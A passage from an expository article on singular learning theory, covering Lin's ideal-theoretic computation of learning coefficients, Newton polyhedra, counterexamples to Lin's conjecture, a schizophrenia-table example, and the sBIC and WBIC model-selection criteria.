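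The choice of generators does not matter either. If $g_1,\dots,g_s$ generate the same ideal as $f_1,\dots,f_r$, then each $g_j$ is a sum $h_1f_1+\cdots+h_rf_r$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$g_j^2 \le (h_1^2+\cdots+h_r^2)(f_1^2+\cdots+f_r^2).$$

The $h_i$ are bounded because the parameter space is compact, so $\sum g_j^2$ is at most a constant times $\sum f_i^2$. Swapping the roles of the $f_i$ and $g_j$ gives the reverse bound. Watanabe's collaborators had already used special cases of this fact to shorten calculations.

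Finally, one can cut the parameter space into finitely many small neighbourhoods. The smallest pole of the whole integral is the smallest pole among the integrals over these neighbourhoods, and the integrals away from the fiber have no poles because $K$ is positive there.

The factor of two arises because the ideal's integral has the exponent $-z/2$, while the zeta function of $K$ has $-z$. With this convention, an ideal with a single generator $f$ has the same threshold as $|f|$. $K$ behaves like $f^2$, so its threshold is half as large. The abstract of Lin's thesis omits this factor. For the cuspidal cubic, the fiber ideal at the cusp is $\langle c^2, c^3\rangle$, which $c^2$ alone generates because $c^3 = c\cdot c^2$. The integral of $|c|^{-2z}$ diverges at $z = 1/2$, so the ideal's threshold is $1/2$ and $\lambda = 1/4$, which matches the direct calculation.

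Lin (2010) proves the bounds on $K$ for discrete models without second derivatives in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, a preprint later revised and published as a journal article in 2017. For $t$ near 1, $-\log t+t-1$ lies between two positive multiples of $(t-1)^2$. Lin substitutes $t = p_i/q_i$, multiplies by $q_i$, and sums over all outcomes. The linear terms add up to $\sum(p_i-q_i) = 0$, so $K$ lies between two positive multiples of $\sum(p_i-q_i)^2$.

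This argument requires every outcome to have positive probability under the true distribution, a condition the article states explicitly. Without it the theorem can fail. For example, if a coin never lands heads, the one-coin model has $K = -\log(1-w) \approx w$ and $\lambda = 1$, whereas the ideal $\langle w\rangle$ would give $1/2$.

The article also widens the class of models. The proof uses the regular base only to obtain the two bounds, so Lin assumes the bounds directly: the theorem holds whenever $K$ lies between two positive multiples of a sum of squared analytic functions. One model that needs this extension is a regression with mean $a\sin(bx)$, standard normal noise, and $x$ uniform on $[0,1]$. When the true mean is zero,

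$$K = \tfrac12\int_0^1 a^2\sin^2(bx)\,dx,$$

which near $b = 0$ lies between two multiples of $a^2b^2$. The ideal is $\langle ab\rangle$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\theta = 2$, as for the two coins. No regular base with finitely many parameters exists here. At the zero mean it would need a separate direction for each of the functions $\sin(bx)$, and these span an infinite-dimensional space.

Lin uses the ideal $I$ to resolve the singularities of $K$ as well as to find $\lambda$. If a change of variables has turned $I$ into a monomial ideal, one generated by monomials, a further series of blow-ups reduces the generators to a single monomial $\mu^\kappa$. Goward found a simple combinatorial recipe for these blow-ups. Lin proves that $K$ then equals $\mu^{2\kappa}$ times a factor that never vanishes. The combined map is therefore a resolution of singularities for $K$, and it puts the log-likelihood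 ratio into Watanabe's standard form.

### Rules for calculating thresholds

Three rules cover many cases. Let $I$ and $J$ be ideals in separate sets of variables, with thresholds and multiplicities $(\lambda_1,\theta_1)$ and $(\lambda_2,\theta_2)$, and suppose that the prior density is a product of one function of each set.

- The sum $I+J$, which takes the generators of both, has the pair $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2,\;\theta_1+\theta_2-1)$, because the integral of $e^{-nK}$ splits into a product.
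- The product $IJ$, which takes every generator of $I$ times every generator of $J$, has the smaller of the two thresholds with its multiplicity. If the thresholds are equal, the multiplicities add. Here it is the zeta function that splits into a product.
- The chain rule says how to change variables: rewrite the generators in the new coordinates, multiply the prior density by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, and take the smallest pair over all points that map to the original one.

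In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the fiber ideal is $\langle\omega_1,\dots,\omega_d\rangle$ in suitable coordinates. Each $\langle\omega_i\rangle$ has the pair $(1,1)$, so their sum has the pair $(d,1)$ and $\lambda = d/2$. For reduced-rank regression with coefficient matrix $uv^T$ and a true matrix of zero, the generators are the products $u_iv_j$, so the fiber ideal is $\langle u_1,\dots,u_a\rangle\langle v_1,\dots,v_b\rangle$. If $a\ge b$, the product rule gives $\lambda = b/2$, with $\theta = 2$ if $a = b$, a result that previously took two blow-ups.

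In the factor analysis example, replace $\psi_i$ by $s_i = a_i^2+\psi_i-1$. The Jacobian determinant is 1, and the ideal becomes

$$\langle s_1,s_2,s_3\rangle+\langle a_1a_2,\;a_1a_3,\;a_2a_3\rangle .$$

The first part has threshold 3. The second part is a monomial ideal, but its generators share variables, so the sum and product rules do not apply to it.

### Newton polyhedra

A geometric formula gives the pair for a monomial ideal. Lin extended the Newton diagram from single functions to ideals by starting from the exponents of every monomial that appears in any generator. The result is the Newton polyhedron of the ideal. Let $(l,\dots,l)$ be the point where the diagonal from the origin enters this polyhedron, and let $\theta$ be the codimension of the face at that point. By Theorem 4.18, the ideal's pair is at most $(1/l,\theta)$ at any point inside the parameter space where the prior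 density is positive. For monomial ideals, the pair equals $(1/l,\theta)$.

The exponents of $a_1a_2$, $a_1a_3$ and $a_2a_3$ are $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. They form a triangle in the plane where the coordinates add up to 2. The diagonal meets this triangle at $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, so the threshold is $3/2$, with multiplicity 1. Adding the 3 from the first part gives $9/2$ at $a_1=a_2=a_3=0$. The fiber also contains points where one of the $a_i$ is non-zero, but the ideal's threshold there is 5, so the minimum is $9/2$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is half of this, $9/4$, while the BIC's count of six parameters gives 3.

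Lin's lecture slides *The Algebraic Geometry of Singular Learning Theory* (2012) give an example in the plane, the ideal $\langle x^4,\,x^2y,\,xy^3,\,y^4\rangle$. The corners of its polyhedron are $(4,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0,4)$, while $(1,3)$ lies inside. The diagonal enters the polyhedron at $(8/5,8/5)$, through the edge from $(2,1)$ to $(0,4)$ on the line $3x+2y = 8$, so the threshold is $5/8$ and the multiplicity is 1. For a model with this fiber ideal, $\lambda$ at the origin would be $5/16$.

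The method also works when the density is a monomial. For a density $|\omega_1^{\tau_1}\cdots\omega_d^{\tau_d}|$, the ray in the direction $(\tau_1+1,\dots,\tau_d+1)$ replaces the diagonal. If the density in the example is proportional to $|x|$ near the origin, the ray has direction $(2,1)$ and enters at the corner $(2,1)$, so the threshold rises to 1 and the multiplicity to 2. Such densities are common even with a uniform prior, because blow-ups have monomial Jacobian determinants.

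The upper bound holds because, near the origin, an analytic function is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute values of its lowest monomials. The sum of the squared generators is therefore at most a constant times a sum of squared monomials, and a smaller function has a smaller threshold. Cancellation between monomials can make the true threshold fall below the bound.

Lin calls an ideal sos-nondegenerate ("sos" for "sum of squares") if no such cancellation occurs. For each bounded face of the polyhedron, the test deletes from the generators every term whose exponent is not on the face. The remaining polynomials must have no common zero at which all the coordinates are non-zero. The bound is exact for every ideal that passes. Piotr Zwiernik showed that monomial ideals always pass, because a sum of squared monomials can vanish only where some coordinate is zero.

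The bound is useful even when it is not exact. Suppose the matrix of first derivatives of $u(\omega)$ has rank $r$ at a matching parameter inside the parameter space. After a linear change of coordinates, only $r$ of the variables appear as linear terms in the generators, and all other monomials have degree two or more. The polyhedron then gives $\lambda \le (r+d)/4$. This is below $d/2$ whenever $r < d$, so one such matching parameter is enough to make the BIC penalty too large. In the factor analysis example, $r = 3$ and $d = 6$, and the bound of $9/4$ is exact.

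### The choice of coordinates

The function $(x+y)^2+y^4$ fails the test. Its polyhedron has corners at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the diagonal enters at $(1,1)$, which gives a bound of 1. On the edge between the corners, the function reduces to $(x+y)^2$, which vanishes along $x=-y$. Substituting $u=x+y$ turns the function into $u^2+y^4$. The diagonal now enters at $(4/3,4/3)$, so the threshold is $3/4$. Lin adds that one cannot discard $y^4$, although it lies above the edge, because $(x+y)^2$ alone has threshold $1/2$.

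Finding such substitutions is the main work in larger models. Lin's slides give the example of a nine-parameter mixture model for $3\times3$ tables, at one of the parameter values that give every cell probability $1/9$. In the original coordinates, a computer calculation gave an upper bound of 8 for the ideal's threshold. Lin then used four of the generators as new coordinates $y_1,\dots,y_4$. The ideal became the sum of $\langle y_1,y_2,y_3,y_4\rangle$ and the product of $\langle a_1,a_2\rangle$ and $\langle d_1,d_2\rangle$. By the sum and product rules, it has threshold $4+2 = 6$ and multiplicity 2.

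Lin wrote a library for the computer algebra system Singular. It constructs Newton polyhedra, finds where a ray enters them, and tests for sos-nondegeneracy. The slides use a similar library for another system, Macaulay2. Neither library finds the substitutions. In the 2017 article, Lin reports that no program computes real log canonical thresholds in general.

Boundaries of the parameter space are another difficulty. Take the function $xy^2$ near the origin, first on the wedge $0\le x\le y$ and then on the wedge $0\le y\le x$. On the first wedge, integrating over $x$ gives

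$$\int_0^\varepsilon\!\!\int_0^y x^{-z}y^{-2z}\,dx\,dy = \frac{1}{1-z}\int_0^\varepsilon y^{1-3z}\,dy,$$

which diverges at $z = 2/3$. On the second wedge, the integral over $y$ already diverges at $z = 1/2$. The function vanishes to second order along the $x$-axis, and the second wedge contains part of that axis, while the first touches it only at the origin. The Newton polyhedron of $xy^2$ gives $1/2$, so on the first wedge it is not even an upper bound. Lin warns that this can be critical in model selection, because the parameter space of a simple model is often part of the boundary of a more complex model's.

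### Which point of the fiber matters?

Theorem 1.11 takes a minimum over the whole fiber, so it would help to know where that minimum occurs. Lin proposed an answer based on the order of a function at a point, which is the lowest degree among the terms of its power series there. The parameters can be grouped into connected sets with the same threshold, or into connected sets with the same order. Lin's Conjecture 3.14 is that both groupings divide the space into smooth pieces that fit together properly along their edges and that, if the prior is positive and smooth, each piece of the first grouping lies inside a piece of the second. According to Lin, this would imply that the smallest threshold occurs at a point of highest order.

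The thesis groups points by threshold alone, and in that form the conjecture fails for $x^2y^2$. The threshold is $1/2$ everywhere on the two axes, but the order is 4 where they cross and 2 elsewhere on them. The 2017 article keeps the conjecture as Conjecture 2.9 but groups points by both threshold and multiplicity. This separates the crossing point, which has multiplicity 2, from the other points on the axes.

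The revised conjecture is false too. A counterexample is $(x^2+y^2-z^2)^2$, which vanishes on a double cone. At radius $\rho$ from the tip, the region where the function is below $\varepsilon$ is a layer around the cone with thickness proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon/\rho$ and area proportional to $\rho\,d\rho$. Adding up the layers gives a volume proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The threshold at the tip is therefore $1/2$ with multiplicity 1, as it is everywhere else on the cone. But the order is 4 at the tip and 2 elsewhere, so one piece of the first grouping contains points of different orders.

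The supposed consequence fails separately, in an example where the two groupings agree. Consider

$$f = (x_1-1)^2\,(x_1^4+x_2^4+\cdots+x_{10}^4)$$

on a box that contains both the origin and part of the hyperplane $x_1 = 1$. These are the only places where $f$ is zero. At the origin the order is 4, and the threshold is $10\cdot\tfrac14 = 5/2$. On the hyperplane the order is only 2, but the threshold is $1/2$. The smallest threshold is thus on the hyperplane, while the highest order is at the origin. The region where $f$ is below a small $\varepsilon$ has volume of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ around the hyperplane and only $\varepsilon^{5/2}$ around the origin.

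This can happen in a statistical model. If the data are normal with identity covariance and a mean vector with coordinates $(x_1-1)x_i^2$, and the true mean is zero, then $K = f/2$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. Checking only the point of highest order would give $5/2$, so a reliable calculation has to compare thresholds along the entire fiber.

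## How well does the method work on data?

Lin's main example is a table of 132 patients with schizophrenia. Evans, Gilula and Guttman had used it to study whether recovery time is connected with how often relatives visit.

| Visits | 2 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years | 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 43 | 16 | 3 |
| Rare | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| None | 9 | 18 | 16 |

The model assumes two hidden groups of patients. Within each group, visits and recovery time are independent, so the probability of row $i$ and column $j$ is

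$$p_{ij} = t\,a_ib_j + (1-t)\,c_id_j .$$

Here $t$ is the first group's share, $a$ and $b$ are its row and column probabilities, and $c$ and $d$ are those of the second group. The model has nine free parameters. Every matrix in it has rank one or two, and rank one means visits and recovery time are independent overall.

### The model's learning coefficients

Theorem 4.23 of Lin's thesis gives $\lambda = 5/2$ at matrices of rank one and $7/2$ at typical matrices of rank two. It gives 4 and $9/2$ at certain rank-two matrices with empty cells.

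The value for rank one comes from parameters at which one group is empty. If $t = 0$, the second group's probabilities $c$ and $d$ must equal the true row and column probabilities, while $a$ and $b$ can be anything. In suitable coordinates, the fiber ideal there is the sum of two ideals. The first is generated by four coordinates that fix $c$ and $d$, and has threshold 4. The second is a product of three ideals: one for $t$, one for the difference between $a$ and the true row probabilities, and one for the difference between $b$ and the true column probabilities. Its threshold is the smallest of their three thresholds, which is 1. The thresholds of the two parts add to 5, so $\lambda = 5/2$. Parameters at which the two groups coincide also give rank one, but their threshold is 6, so they do not determine $\lambda$. At a rank-two matrix with no empty cells, seven coordinates generate the ideal,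 so $\lambda = 7/2$.

The 2017 article drops the values 4 and $9/2$, and Lin rightly restricts the theorem there to matrices with positive entries. If exactly one cell has true probability zero, two non-negative parameters, one from each group, must be zero. $K$ grows in proportion to these parameters instead of to their squares, as it did for the coin that never lands heads, so each contributes 1 to $\lambda$. The other parameters contribute 3, because the rank-two matrices with a zero in that cell form a set of dimension six. The learning coefficient is therefore 5. The thesis gives 4 because it treats $K$ as a sum of squares here too.

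### The comparison with the exact value

The exact log marginal likelihood of the table, with uniform priors, is $-273.19$. Lin's approximation subtracts $\tfrac72\log 132$ from the maximized log-likelihood, $-258.83$, which gives about $-275.9$. For comparison, the BIC score is $-278.36$ in the thesis and $-280.80$ in the article.

| Method | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| Exact integration | $-273.19$ |
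| $\lambda = 7/2$ | $-275.92$ |
| BIC with $d = 7$ | $-275.92$ |
| BIC with $d = 8$ (thesis) | $-278.36$ |
| BIC with $d = 9$ (article) | $-280.80$ |

Lin's approximation is closer than either of the BIC scores he reports, but the comparison is unfair to the BIC. The $3\times3$ matrices of rank at most two form a set of dimension 8, and requiring the entries to sum to 1 reduces this to 7. With $d = 7$, the BIC has the same penalty as Lin's formula. Drton and Plummer describe using the model's dimension instead of the parameter count as standard practice for singular models. The article says that the BIC with $d = 9$ would be "erroneously applied", but it does not give the score for $d = 7$.

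The remaining error of 2.73 comes mostly from the constant term, which both formulas leave out. This error is larger than $\tfrac12\log 132 = 2.44$, the penalty for one extra parameter, so a single exact value cannot confirm the learning coefficient. Using $\lambda = 5/2$ would give $-271.03$, slightly closer to the exact value than the result for $\lambda = 7/2$, even though the table is far from independent (its chi-squared statistic is about 35 on four degrees of freedom).

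The choice of penalty would not change the conclusion either. The exact log marginal likelihood of the independence model, which has four parameters, is $-286.18$, so the data favour the two-group model over it by a factor of about 440,000. Under the BIC, this factor is 140,000 with $d = 7$ and about 1,100 with $d = 9$.

The singular correction matters when the true matrix has rank one. The BIC with $d = 7$ then subtracts $\tfrac72\log n$ from the two-group model's score instead of the correct $\tfrac52\log n$. With 132 patients, the BIC understates the model's marginal likelihood by a factor of 132.

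### Which true distribution?

To use the right coefficient, one has to know the rank of the true matrix, which is what the analysis is supposed to find out. Lin's thesis offers an answer for exponential families, the class that includes all discrete and Gaussian models. Their densities have the form $h(x)\exp(\eta\cdot T(x) - A(\eta))$, where $\eta$ is the parameter vector and $T(x)$ summarizes the observation. Let $\hat\mu$ be the average of $T$ over the data. The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\eta$ is the parameter at which the expected value of $T$ equals $\hat\mu$. Subtracting the average log-likelihood at $\eta$ from its value at $\hat\eta$ gives

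$$A(\eta) - A(\hat\eta) - (\eta-\hat\eta)\cdot\hat\mu ,$$

and this is exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the distribution at $\hat\eta$ to the distribution at $\eta$. The marginal likelihood is therefore the maximum likelihood times $\int e^{-nK(\omega)}\varphi(\omega)\,d\omega$, where the maximum likelihood distribution takes the place of the truth in $K$. This is the idea behind Theorem 1.17. As Lin points out, all the methods for Kullback-Leibler functions then apply without any knowledge of the true distribution.

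The identity is exact, but the large-sample formula built on it applies to data whose proportions stay fixed as the sample grows. The formula also requires the estimate to lie in the model. The patients' table has rank three, so it lies just outside. Lin instead uses the best-fitting distribution inside the model, whose expected counts differ from the observed ones by at most 0.13.

A more serious problem is that the estimate almost never has rank one, even when the true distribution does, because sampling noise disturbs the proportions. The method then returns $7/2$, the same penalty as the BIC. In the article, Lin calls this use of the maximum likelihood distribution "admittedly simplistic" and refers readers to Drton and Plummer.

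### Averaging over submodels

In December 2011 Russell Steele, Sturmfels and Watanabe organized a workshop on singular learning theory at the American Institute of Mathematics. Drton and Martyn Plummer began their collaboration at a workshop at the institute. Their article appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 2017 with a published discussion.

Drton and Plummer start from the same difficulty. An estimate can replace the true distribution in the likelihood, which changes continuously with the distribution, but the learning coefficient jumps, so an estimate near a singularity gives the wrong value. Averaging $n^{-\lambda}$ over the model's posterior distribution does not help. The posterior assigns probability zero to the rank-one matrices inside the rank-two model, so the average again gives the BIC with the model's dimension.

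Their solution is to give each submodel a probability of its own. Let $\lambda_{ij}$ and $\theta_{ij}$ be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of model $i$ when the truth is a typical member of its submodel $j$. If $\hat P_i$ is the maximum likelihood of model $i$, the approximation for that case is

$$L_{ij} = \hat P_i\,\frac{(\log n)^{\theta_{ij}-1}}{n^{\lambda_{ij}}} .$$

The score for model $i$ should be an average of the $L_{ij}$, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the submodels. With equal prior probabilities, these are proportional to the marginal likelihoods, which are the unknowns. Drton and Plummer therefore use the approximations as weights too, and solve

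$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{j\le i} L_{ij}\,L_j}{\sum_{j\le i} L_j}\qquad\text{for all } i,$$

where $j\le i$ means that model $j$ is contained in model $i$ or equal to it. They present these equations as a heuristic and do not derive them from the exact marginal likelihoods. The smallest model has no submodels, so its score is the ordinary BIC. Each larger model then needs only the positive root of a quadratic equation, and exactly one such root exists. The logarithm of $L_i$ is the singular BIC, or sBIC.

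For the patients, call independence model 1 and the two-group model 2. Lin's results give $\lambda_{21} = 5/2$ and $\lambda_{22} = 7/2$, and independence has $\lambda_{11} = 2$. The equation for the larger model is

$$L_2^2 + (L_1 - L_{22})L_2 - L_{21}L_1 = 0 .$$

Independence fits the table so badly that $L_1$ is negligible, and the solution is within 0.001 of $-275.92$ on the log scale. If both models fitted a table of the same size equally well, the BIC with $d = 7$ would favour independence by a factor of about 1,500. The equation would give a factor of 12, close to the 11.5 one would get if one knew that the true distribution had rank one. The score moves between the two coefficients depending on the data.

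Drton and Plummer prove that, as the sample size grows, sBIC selects the smallest true model with probability tending to 1, and that for typical true distributions the difference between sBIC and the log marginal likelihood stays bounded. The proof assumes that the likelihood ratios between true models stay bounded, which can fail for mixtures of normal distributions. The BIC also selects the smallest true model with probability tending to 1 in many singular settings, so any advantage of sBIC in selecting models there has to appear at moderate sample sizes.

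### Tests of the criterion

One simulation used reduced-rank regression with 10 responses, 15 covariates and a true coefficient matrix of rank 5. With 300 observations, sBIC selected the correct rank in the vast majority of 200 simulated data sets, while the BIC selected rank 3 or 4 in almost all of them. With 1,000 observations, each criterion was wrong only twice.

A second simulation shows how much the result can depend on the prior. The data are answers to eight yes-or-no items from a population with four hidden classes of equal size, and the task is to find the number of classes, up to six. The prior on the class sizes is a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\phi$. A small $\phi$ makes nearly empty classes likely. Drton and Plummer did not have exact learning coefficients for this model, so they used a formula based on upper bounds, in which each unneeded class adds $\phi/2$ to $\lambda$.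 The BIC adds $9/2$ per class, one half for each of its nine parameters. The table gives the number of correct choices in 100 samples.

| Observations | BIC | sBIC, $\phi = 4$ | sBIC, $\phi = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 85 | 61 |
| 100 | 53 | 96 | 62 |
| 500 | 100 | 97 | 83 |

At small sample sizes the gain over the BIC is large, but it requires a suitable $\phi$. With the uniform prior, $\phi = 1$, which would be a natural default, sBIC chose all six classes in almost every case. Drton and Plummer recommend setting $\phi$ to half the number of items or slightly more. In another setting, with 15 items and three classes, the BIC was right every time, while sBIC with the recommended $\phi = 7.5$ was right in 82 of 100 samples of size 50. The milder penalty, which helps when the BIC chooses too few classes, reduces accuracy when the BIC is already right.

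### Objections from the discussion

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, object that sBIC gives up the BIC's main attraction. The BIC only requires counting parameters, while sBIC requires someone to work out learning coefficients for each model. Drton and Plummer reply that bounds on these coefficients are often easy to find and already improve on the parameter count. The class-size experiment supports this, but it also shows that the user must choose among bounds that give very different answers.

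Robert and Rousseau also ask why anyone who wants a Bayesian answer should not compute the marginal likelihood itself. Approximations like sBIC avoid choosing a full prior only by leaving the rest of the prior's influence in the bounded error, and that influence can be substantial. Drton and Plummer cite an analysis of exchange rates by Lopes and West, who used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of random sampling, with two slightly different priors. The probability of three hidden factors rather than two was 12 per cent with one prior and 2 per cent with the other. The Bayes factor changed almost sevenfold, and sBIC cannot reproduce such a change because it uses the prior only through the learning coefficients. But sBIC needs no sampling, and its computation consists mainly of fitting each model once.

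The amount of computation grows with the number of models, because every submodel has to be fitted. A model's score can also change when a submodel is added to or removed from the list of candidates. Drton and Plummer concede that a score without this dependence would be more appealing. It would require an approximation that holds uniformly for all true distributions, both near singularities and away from them, and they knew of no such result in statistics.

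The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which Watanabe published in 2013, is an alternative to sBIC that needs no learning coefficients but does need a full prior and random sampling. Drton and Plummer found in a regression experiment that WBIC's choices of rank varied more than sBIC's, but they used a default prior and say that tuning it would help. In a discussion of Drton and Plummer's article, Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016) compare the two criteria and find that WBIC tends to overestimate the marginal likelihood of normal mixtures, most clearly with 50 observations.

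### Tree models and estimates by sampling

Zwiernik applied the algebraic approach to trees of binary variables whose inner nodes are all hidden. The smallest such model has one hidden variable, three observed variables and seven parameters. If the observed variables are actually independent, the fiber again contains points where one hidden state has probability $t = 0$. At these points the fiber ideal has four generators, three for the observed variables' marginal probabilities and one for $t$, because every dependence between the variables is a multiple of $t$. This gives $\lambda = 2$, while the BIC uses $7/2$. Drton, Lin, Luca Weihs and Zwiernik later found the coefficients for Gaussian trees and forests, and Drton and Plummer call the results of using these coefficients in sBIC promising. Weihs also wrote an R package for sBIC.

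Sampling can also estimate $\lambda$. If $Z(n) = \int e^{-nK}\varphi\,d\omega$ behaves like $Cn^{-\lambda}$, then differentiating $-\log Z(n)$ with respect to $n$ shows that the average of $K$, over parameters drawn with density proportional to $e^{-nK}\varphi$, is about $\lambda/n$. Multiplying the sample average of $K$ by $n$ therefore estimates $\lambda$. WBIC relies on the same relation, but raises the likelihood to the power $1/\log n$ before sampling, so that the average log-likelihood is below its maximum by about $\lambda\log n$, the required penalty. A multiplicity above 1 slows the convergence. For the two-coin model with a fair truth, the estimate is too low by about $1/\log n$, which is still 0.14 at $n = 1{,}000$.

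For neural networks, sampling is usually the only practical option. Drton and Plummer list work by Miki Aoyagi on learning coefficients for three-layer networks and restricted Boltzmann machines, but each such result takes a separate algebraic analysis. Modern networks have millions or billions of parameters, their outputs are often not polynomial in those parameters, and nobody knows the true distribution or its fiber. Researchers therefore start a sampler at the trained parameters, keep it nearby and measure how far the loss rises on average. This gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient, which describes the neighbourhood of one solution. The estimate can be wrong if the sampler explores that neighbourhood poorly. Researchers can check the method on reduced-rank regression, a two-layer network with linear units whose learning coefficients are known exactly.
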